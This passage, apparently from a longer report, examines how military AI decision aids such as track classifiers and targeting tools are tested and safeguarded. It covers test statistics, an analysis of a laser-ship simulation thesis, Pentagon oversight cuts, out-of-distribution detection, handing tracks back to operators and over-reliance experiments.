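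A navy can come close to this for aircraft returning to a carrier in peacetime, but nobody has the operational profile of the next war, in which the opponent may use new weapons, jam the radar and attack from unexpected directions. Even a change of region can make a model unreliable. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it is trained on Houston, it won't necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. According to ARI, an American advocacy group, Maven had a similar problem. Its early training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until its training data included new satellite images of that country.

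An opponent who looks for weaknesses causes a worse problem than a new landscape. Suppose the aid fails on one unusual flight path, which makes up one in 100,000 of the tracks from which the test is drawn. A test with 30,000 tracks will miss the flaw about 74 per cent of the time, and the testers will then report that the aid fails on fewer than one track in 10,000. That figure is correct for the mix of tracks they tested, but if the opponent discovers the unusual path and sends every missile along it, the aid will fail every time.

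An opponent has to find a flaw in the aid before exploiting it, and that is difficult without access to the aid. Airliners and friendly fighters also keep flying in wartime, but they don't try to fool the aid. A test that finds no errors is therefore better evidence about the danger to those aircraft than about the danger from enemy missiles, though jamming and crowded skies will make wartime conditions different from the test for all of them.

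### A laser, a ship and 420 simulated battles

The simulated laser-armed ship mentioned at the start shows that test scores need careful reading. *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms* (Edwards, 2021) reports its results in enough detail to check, but the thesis predates ChatGPT, and its simple methods don't show what current models can do.

Edwards trained three algorithms on 273 simulated battles and preferred the decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the attacking drones to predict whether the ship will win. He tested the tree on 69 new battles. The ship shot the armed drones first in 34 of them, and the tree correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of those.

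The tree predicted 33 of the 34 test battles correctly, or 97 per cent, but with so few battles the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. A program that always predicted a win, without looking at the drones, should get about 30 of the 34 right, because the ship had won 89 per cent of the training battles under this tactic. Another algorithm wrongly predicted victory in three of the test battles, so at least three were defeats and the always-win program could have scored no more than 31. The tree did better than that, but its lead may be only two battles.

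Adding the two tactics together makes the tables more informative. Edwards retrained the tree after the first 69 battles and tested it on another 69. Finally, he trained it on all the battles plus a few extra ones.

| Battles | Correct | Predicted defeat, ship won | Predicted win, ship lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 69 new battles | 60 (87%) | 8 | 1 |
| Second 69 new battles | 60 (87%) | 1 | 8 |
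| All 420, final model | 404 (96%) | 9 | 7 |

(In the thesis, the second batch has a row for each tactic that is off by one, but the total is right.)

The abstract reports an accuracy of 96 per cent. That figure seems to come from testing the final tree on the same 420 battles that Edwards had used to train it, so the tree had already been given the answers. On new battles, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

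The tree was equally accurate on both new batches, but its errors were more harmful in the second. It mistook one defeat for a victory in the first batch and eight in the second. A captain who relied on the overall score would have noticed no change. Edwards looked at the individual battles and found some unlike anything in the training data. When suicide drones attacked alone, they never sank the ship, even in waves of 300. In one of the new battles they came with many fighter drones, a tactic a real opponent would probably think of fairly early. The fighters can't damage a ship, but they shielded the suicide drones long enough for them to get through.

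All of these tests covered the model alone. It received the exact number and type of the attacking drones, which a real ship would have to estimate with its sensors, and no officer used its predictions. Edwards also didn't measure how many ships survived when the model chose the tactic. That would be a more useful test of a decision aid, which ought to beat the simple rule of always shooting the armed drones first. As a next step, he suggests building the aid into the wargame and trying it with people.

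### How good is the simulation?

Edwards says that his simulated ship "does not match real-world systems". If a real laser took twice as long as the simulated one to destroy each drone, a real ship would lose battles that the simulated ship wins. The model's test score would stay the same, because the training and test battles would share the error. Simulation makes 30,000 trials practical, but running a million more would only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs in the simulation.

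Engineers can correct an error of this kind by firing the laser at a drone and timing it, but they can't test the opponent's decisions this way. Probasco and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Armed forces still give commanders unvalidated models to help them think through a campaign. Even weather forecasts, which rest on well-understood laws and enormous amounts of data, are reliable only about a week ahead.

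There are too few wars to check a campaign model against. Suppose a model gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of success, and the plan succeeds. It would also succeed half the time if the true chance were 50 per cent. Researchers would need the results of nearly 40 comparable campaigns, all forecast at 70 per cent, to tell these two cases apart by the usual statistical standards. Weapons and armies would change before that many campaigns had been fought.

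An unvalidated simulation is still worth running because it can expose a weakness. The fighters that shielded the suicide drones are a reason to worry about Edwards's model, whatever the laser's exact power. The ship's many simulated victories are much weaker evidence that it would survive a real attack.

Language models are also harder to test, because testers have to know what a tool will be used for. Probasco and colleagues contrast a tool that calculates what a sniper could see from a given point with products promoted as an all-purpose "battle buddy". Testers can check the sniper tool against the terrain. The all-purpose assistant might identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone, and good results on one task are weak evidence of how well it does the others. Its conversational style also encourages people to try it on tasks that nobody has tested.

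### Why do aircraft pass, then?

Regulators certify airliners to a far stricter standard than one failure in 10,000. A failure that would bring the aircraft down may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that proving this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

Engineers get around this by identifying the system's hazards, deriving requirements from them, and checking that the design and the code meet those requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if this work leaves them 95 per cent confident that the system contains no faults, n hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. Testing alone would give even odds of n more hours without a failure.

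The same authors think this approach is unavailable for learned models, because engineers can't yet understand how the models work well enough to explain why they should be free of faults. Confidence in these models therefore has to come mostly from testing, which they consider too weak for anything beyond everyday risks. Another school tries to build confidence in the model itself through careful training and automated examination, and the authors see merit in both approaches. They regard proposals to guarantee an AI system's safety by proof as speculative.

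Navies put officers in charge of missiles without examining how their brains work, after examinations and exercises that involve far fewer than 30,000 trials. The comparison with learned models is fair, but examiners already know a great deal about people, including which mistakes a competent officer almost never makes. They have no comparable experience with learned models, whose errors can be strange. Officers on different ships also tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model will all make the same one.

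How much this matters depends on the aid. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing might establish a failure rate of about one in 1,000, although a statistically valid result is hard to get. That rate may be good enough for a tool that summarises cables for users who can look up the originals. An air-defence system that shot down friendly aircraft at that rate would have shot down 41 among the allied flights over Iraq in 2003.

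### Learning from use

The most practical approach is for a navy to put an aid on a few ships, watch how it performs, and extend its use as the evidence grows. That way, it doesn't have to prove everything before the first deployment.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers could, in principle, build confidence in a system while it is in service. In the first year only a few copies are in use, so engineers might need confidence in 100,000 hours of operation instead of a billion. If they have good grounds to trust the design, 10,000 hours of testing without failures is enough. A first year without failures then supports confidence in the second, when more copies are in use, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop, in which finding and repairing faults during service makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some of the repairs are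 imperfect.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this method when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it where engineers started with sound reasons for confidence, but a learned model lacks those reasons. The first users also face a higher risk than later ones.

For a decision aid, the navy could lower that early risk by having the software label every track without showing the labels to any officer. The ten ships from the earlier example would collect about 150,000 tracks in a month, and most of the objects would be airliners, fishing boats or friendly aircraft whose identity someone could confirm. If the aid never called one of them hostile, its false-alarm rate would probably be below one in 50,000. This would be excellent evidence for ordinary patrols, but almost no evidence about whether the aid can recognise an attack, since nobody would have attacked.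 If engineers retrain the model every month, each version also needs its own month of testing, which will end just as the next version replaces it.

Monitoring also works only if people report what goes wrong. Airlines report incidents promptly, and investigators look into them without trying to assign blame. CSET wants something similar for military aids, with regular recertification of the units that use them, performance data shared with analysts, and records of software flaws and user mistakes. The long delay over the Minab report is not encouraging, though the armed forces could act on its findings without publishing them.

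### Does Directive 3000.09 cover decision aids?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, contains the definition of an autonomous weapon given at the start. It also defines a semi-autonomous weapon system, which needs a human to "select and engage specific targets", according to ARI's quotation from the 2023 edition.

Both definitions concern weapon systems. The directive would probably cover an aid built into a ship's missile system, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It seems less likely to cover a program that drafts convoy plans, or one that lists targets for officers to approve and hand to a pilot, because neither belongs to a particular weapon. Lawyers could argue about the cases in between. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

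The definitions may already be out of date. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish reprint of a Bloomberg report, says a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the policy. It also says the existing policy requires reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new version describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems are developed, testers will need to know how often an officer notices a bad action and stops it in time, which is harder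 to determine than how often an officer approves a bad recommendation from a decision aid.

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in general, including aids that aren't part of a weapon (reproduced in Johnson). One principle requires AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and calls for their safety and effectiveness to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. As written, this covers retrained models as well as new ones. But the principle doesn't set a minimum number of trials or an acceptable error rate, and a general-purpose language model has no well-defined use unless someone specifies one.

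ARI wants Congress to go further and make developers demonstrate robustness and reliability before they win a contract. Developers would have to disclose the training data, the tests they ran and the known ways the system fails. This would give buyers better information when they have the most influence. But most of it would be about the model alone, since a developer without a contract will rarely have access to a warship's sensors or a trained crew.

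### Who checks the tests?

The armed services run most of their own operational tests. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the tests and reports to Congress. By law, it must oversee major programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that it or the defence secretary adds.

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would improve the forces' readiness and efficiency. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* adds that the office would also keep 15 military staff and one senior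 leader.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

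Decision aids may be particularly exposed to this. The Pentagon can buy new technology through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which suits software and prototypes. In February 2026 the test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route. The office's own staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid the operational tests that the law requires. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

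The cuts also removed people who are hard to replace. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the office's outside experts are "people you can’t just grab off the street". The need for such experts will grow as weapons rely more on AI and complex software. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires of the office.

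DOT&E's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive, saying that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations. Both accounts could be true of different programmes. GAO also found that several factors had shortened the oversight list, so the staff cuts may not be the only cause. A smaller office doesn't mean that the services have stopped testing. The published findings concern the capacity to catch faults, and they don't identify any aid that reached troops with an undetected fault. The case for the cuts is also thin. In August 2026 a group of senators complained in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the department had still not provided any analysis to justify them.

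### What about NATO?

NATO has published more about what it wants from AI than about what a decision aid must be shown to do. In a 2021 statement quoted by Probasco and colleagues, the alliance aims for "cognitive superiority" and for technology that helps commanders anticipate, think, decide and act, but the statement sets no test for that technology. A more modest Australian defence paper from 2020 judged high-level strategic decisions to be beyond the AI of the time and recommended following research on tools that support the people who make those decisions.

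NATO has its own version of Maven. An ally that buys an American aid may receive American test results with it. The ally could learn a good deal about the model from those results, but less about how the aid performs with European radars, and very little about how a Dutch or Polish crew would use it under their own rules on the use of force. It would therefore have to repeat the most expensive tests itself.

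## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Testing shows roughly how often an aid fails, but it doesn't make failures rarer or less harmful. Johnson sorts the measures that do into four strategies: safer design, safety margins, safe failure and operating procedures. Engineers used all four long before machine learning. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies them to learned models and illustrates them with older examples. Filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen is safer design, because the airship can't burn in the same way. Making a vessel's walls thicker than necessary adds a safety margin. A fuse fails safely because it cuts the current, and audits and training are procedures.

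### Safer design: removing misleading clues

In an earlier example, all the hostile training tracks came from one type of radar, so the classifier learned to recognise the radar. Engineers could prevent this by leaving out the radar type and anything else that has no causal connection with whether a track is hostile. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend this, along with models simple enough for people to read and check for such quirks. They don't accept an explanation added afterwards to a complex model as a substitute, because it isn't the rule the model uses.

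The evidence comes from civilian benchmarks. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) judges an image classifier's features by whether they are necessary and sufficient for the right answer, and reports consistent improvements on images that differ from the training data.

Removing misleading clues can reduce accuracy, because they are often useful until conditions change. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes a test in which people marked the words in a text that justified its label, and researchers replaced the other words with noise. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent on familiar text and rose by 1.5 per cent on a new kind. In another test, it fell on both.

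If the first two figures are percentage points and all errors matter equally, the change is worthwhile only when at least 87 per cent of the work is in unfamiliar conditions. If only a tenth of the work is in unfamiliar conditions, an error there has to do more than 60 times as much harm as one in familiar conditions. A navy might accept that trade-off for an aid that has to work on the first day of a war.

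Engineers also have to decide which clues are causal. A silent transponder doesn't cause an attack, but an aid that ignored transponders would lose one of its best ways to recognise friendly aircraft.

### Safety margins: preparing for the worst mix of tracks

Johnson counts careful validation of the training data as a safety reserve, together with enough time and resources for training. Varshney and Alemzadeh give a mathematical version, for cases where engineers don't know some condition θ that the model will meet. Let R(h, θ) be the expected harm from model h under that condition, and R*(θ) the least harm any model could do if its engineers had known θ. They then choose the h that minimises

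max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

This formula picks the model with the smallest worst-case shortfall. The unknown condition could be the share of hostile tracks, which made the alarm threshold hard to choose earlier. The table applies the formula to the same three thresholds for the patrol of 1,000 tracks and the raid of 110, counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 1,000.

| Threshold | Harm on patrol | Harm in the raid | Worst shortfall |
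|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 101 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Middle | 20 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Loose | 101 | 101 | 80 |

The loose threshold is clearly better under the formula, but the formula accounts only for the model. The crew would soon start ignoring the many false alarms on patrol, and so would lose the benefit in the raid.

CSET recommends that commanders instead prepare their forces to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. This avoids the false alarms if somebody recognises the raid in time. Arguments, not trials, support using either approach in a military aid.

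### Safe failure: handing the track back

A classifier with a reject option reports when it can't give a reliable answer, and a person then examines the case. Johnson proposes a broader form of self-monitoring, which she calls metacognition. Her list of 14 capabilities includes estimating the uncertainty in the aid's data and outputs, detecting unfamiliar situations, predicting failures and recording past ones. When the aid detects a problem, it alerts the operator and returns to manual operation.

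For a single track, the aid would first check whether the radar data are complete and consistent. It would then check whether one label scores clearly higher than the others, and whether the track resembles anything in the training data. If any check fails, the aid would pass the track to the operator, ideally with the reason.

The last two checks catch different problems. A track that scores 0.51 for "fighter" and 0.49 for "airliner" is uncertain, even if the training data contain thousands like it. A new type of drone that scores 0.99 for "missile" is unfamiliar, despite its high score. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore suggest always sending rare combinations of features to a person.

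Neither check would catch the friendly fighter with the dead transponder. It is fast, silent and approaching, so it closely resembles the hostile tracks in the training data, and nothing would prompt the aid to refer it to a person.

Johnson's scheme is a proposal. Walker, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI*, add equations, including a variable they call the system's "mood". A run of successes, such as 380 harmless drone swarms, improves the mood and makes the system more confident and more willing to take risks. They prove that the resulting multiplier stays between 0 and 1, but this is true of any formula of that form and doesn't show that the system will be cautious at the right moments. Johnson and Karimi (a different Johnson), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, propose metacognition for AI in general and suggest benchmarks to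 measure it, and the military version needs such benchmarks too.

### How well can software detect an unfamiliar track?

Researchers usually study this by training an image classifier on one collection, showing it images from others, and measuring how well a detector separates the two. One measure is the ranking score from the factory inspection example, on which guessing gets 50 per cent. Another is how many unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes "far" cases, such as handwritten digits shown to a model trained on photographs of objects, from "near" ones that resemble the training categories.

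Detectors do fairly well on far cases. *OODD* (2025) reports a ranking score of 93.6 per cent on one standard benchmark, compared with 82.4 for the next best method. It also notes that near cases overlap considerably with familiar images. In a test in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), 24.5 per cent of near cases still passed as familiar at the 95 per cent setting. Even that result is optimistic, because the training included unlabelled images from the same unfamiliar collection, which a navy wouldn't have for a weapon it had never seen.

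If these rates held at sea, an aid that received 600 tracks in an hour, 10 of them from a new type of drone, would hand back about 37. Around 30 of those would be ordinary tracks, and two or three of the 10 drones would still get an ordinary label.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most current methods can't solve the problem even in principle. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories. They trained one on aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell a dog from a cat, and a detector that used its features scored 53.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a classifier that separates missiles from airliners mainly by speed might have no feature that distinguishes a slow new drone from a light aircraft.

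They also trained a separate program on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. It still couldn't separate the two cleanly on difficult image collections, because the classifier had never captured the difference. Larger models, groups of models and training on sample outliers didn't remove this fault.

Newer detectors may still be useful. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports competitive and stable averages across several benchmarks, though not the best result on each, and finds that several older methods work much better on some datasets than on others. But an opponent's next drone isn't in any of those datasets, so the navy can't judge from a good average how well its detector will do on that drone. Simple rules can cover part of the gap, for example by handing back any track faster than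 everything in the training data.

### Sixty extra decisions an hour

Suppose the aid receives 600 tracks an hour and returns 10 per cent of them to the operators without an answer. The operators then have 60 more decisions to make each hour, or one a minute, than if the aid answered every track. In the earlier queue model, an operator who clears two a minute would be late on 22 per cent of these decisions.

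Then an opponent attacks with something new. The figures are again assumed.

| | Ordinary hour | Novel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks per hour | 600 | 900 |
| Share handed back | 10% | 30% |
| Decisions per minute | 1 | 4.5 |
| Time for each | 30 s | 45 s |
| Operators needed just to keep up | 1 | 4 |

The last row is rounded to whole people and does not account for delays when many tracks arrive at once. The attack raises the number of tracks by half but the operators' work nearly sevenfold, because the aid leaves more tracks for them to identify and those tracks are harder. The aid still saves a great deal of work, since without it operators would have to identify all 900 tracks. But a navy that staffed the console for an ordinary hour will have only one person there during the attack.

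Engineers could limit the aid to two handbacks a minute, but 2.5 tracks a minute would then have either no label or one that the aid's own checks had marked as unreliable. The aid could also group twelve similar drones into one decision, which saves time, but a mistake would then apply to all twelve.

Varshney and Alemzadeh accept handing cases back to people only when they have enough time to decide. When there are only milliseconds, they say, the only suitable options resemble a train's dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. A ship under attack has no equivalent, because it may sink if it holds fire and may hit an airliner if it shoots.

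Even when there is time, operators may be as unprepared to take over as people were in the autopilot accidents. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) suggests that dividing the work carefully, and designing the display for that division, can help.

### Should the aid take over when time runs short?

Johnson and colleagues proposed adaptive automation, which raises the level of automation as time runs short, but they didn't test it. It also conflicts with metacognition. In a fast, unfamiliar attack, metacognition makes the aid more likely to hand tracks back to the officer, while adaptive automation makes the ship more likely to take decisions away from the officer. Designers have to specify in advance which rule takes priority.

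Supporters of automation can argue that defence may be impossible without it. The fastest missile that Jones and colleagues modelled left about five seconds for each of 17 decision points. Requiring human approval against such a missile means accepting a hit. Supporters can also say that human judgement still plays a part, because a commander decides beforehand what the aid may shoot at and when.

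Critics can reply that the commander made that decision without seeing this attack, and the engineers probably didn't foresee it either. The system then removes the officer when the aid is least tested. Berzins wrote in 2021 that AI wouldn't be trustworthy enough for full autonomous control of weapons in the foreseeable future. AI has improved a lot since then, but it still detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, which supports his caution.

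The disagreement depends partly on how often a ship switches to automatic mode by mistake. In an example with assumed figures, a ship with 300 people aboard has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a raid with human approval and a 90 per cent chance in automatic mode. If everyone dies when the ship is lost, automatic mode saves 120 lives per raid on average. But each mistaken switch has a 1 per cent chance of destroying an airliner with 300 people aboard, or 3 deaths on average. Automatic mode therefore saves lives overall if there are fewer than 40 mistaken switches for each real raid.

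If the attack is so new that automatic mode raises the chance of survival to only 55 per cent, it saves 15 lives per raid, and the limit drops to five false switches. An opponent could also cause false switches by faking raids near a busy air route.

A narrower form of automation seems easier to justify. Kroll and Berzins describe bounding a learned system so that engineers can claim anything it does within those bounds is safe. They warn, though, that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. For example, a ship might fire automatically only at targets flying below 100 metres and faster than sound. Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing at about 380 knots, would have been outside those limits. But the limits wouldn't help against slow drones, and they depend on correct track data and a crew that knows which mode the system is in. Both were missing when a Patriot battery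 shot down the F/A-18.

### Warnings that come before the crisis

Berzins's team recommended early-warning alerts but didn't test them.

An alert based on many tracks can be more reliable than a judgement about one. Suppose the aid normally hands back 10 per cent of tracks and counts its handbacks in each batch of 50, which takes five minutes at the ordinary rate. A batch will contain five handbacks on average. If the aid warns the crew at 10 or more, chance alone will cause a false warning about every three and a half hours. Raising the threshold to 15 reduces this to about once in seven weeks. During an attack that raises the share of handbacks to 30 per cent, a batch will trigger a warning 96 per cent of the time with a threshold of 10, but only 55 per cent of the time with a threshold of 15.

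These figures hold only if tracks are independent, and a storm that distorts many of them at once would cause more false warnings. The alert is also too slow for a surprise attack, since a missile that arrives in 50 seconds will hit before the batch is complete. It works better for slower changes, such as a move to a new region or a fault that develops in a radar.

### Judging before the advice appears

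Operating procedures can also make over-reliance less likely. For example, a console could hide the aid's label until the officer has entered their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this order with members of the public. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of three invented defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in the third. When the AI was wrong, people were more accurate if they had given their own judgement first.

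The paper took its procedure from a real tool that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the tool's rating first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

More recent evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias, particularly among people with little inclination to think hard. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that wrong AI predictions sharply reduced people's performance at comparing faces, but it describes the evidence for deciding first as preliminary.

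Users also tend to dislike these measures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often frustrating or cumbersome for users. Too much interruption can add to mental load and reduce performance.

An officer who needs 30 seconds to identify a track unaided, but has only 25, can't judge every track independently. A planning staff usually has time to form its own judgment, for instance by sketching two courses of action before opening the aid's list. On a quiet watch, the console could hide the aid's label on one in ten of the 30 tracks an officer reviews each hour. This would take 12 minutes of an eight-hour watch, give the officer 24 unaided identifications, and show whether their skills were declining. The argument for this compromise has no empirical evidence behind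 it.

A warning label takes less time. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify invented tissue samples with a biased aid. Students who read that the aid was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, however, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people who had no aid. The students could do the task well alone, so an aid that performs better than its user might still be worth having. But a console could easily state the error rate instead of the accuracy.

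### Limits, rehearsals and withdrawal

CSET recommends that commanders authorise an aid only for a particular time, place and context, and that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination. Such limits keep a convoy planner from using a cable-summarising tool to pick targets. Kroll and Berzins point out that an adversarial example can still fool the aid well within the approved conditions. Strict limits may also rule out the aid at the start of a war, when commanders will be under the most pressure to waive them.

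The simplest way to rehearse failures, as Berzins's team recommended, is to switch off the aid partway through a simulated raid and time how long the crew needs to rebuild its picture of the raid. Instructors should sometimes leave the aid on and feed the crew wrong labels, because a real failure may give no sign. They should do this in a simulator, since a false label on a live console could cause a real accident. Vicente and Matute cite their earlier finding that people who had worked with a biased aid kept making the same kind of mistake after it was gone, so a crew may repeat the aid's errors even when practicing with it off.

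Combining records from several ships can reveal a problem that no single crew would notice. Suppose an aid wrongly calls one track in 10,000 hostile, and each of ten ships follows 15,000 tracks a month. Each ship should average 1.5 such errors a month, but will have three or more by chance about one month in five, so three reports from one crew wouldn't show whether the aid had become worse. The ten ships together should average 15, and would have 30 or more by chance less than once in 2,000 months. CSET wants each unit to have a responsible AI officer to keep such records. This would take up officers' time, and the records would still omit any error that the crew didn't notice.

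Someone then needs the authority to act on the records. The Pentagon's AI principles, which Johnson reproduces, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. They don't specify what error rate should trigger this or who decides. A navy could set the threshold before deployment, when nobody is yet defending the programme or relying on the aid in battle. Withdrawing an aid is dangerous if the crew can't manage without it. The navy can return to the previous version of a model if retraining caused the fault, but not if the fault was there from the start. A command that has moved six or more older systems into Maven may no longer be able to go back to them.
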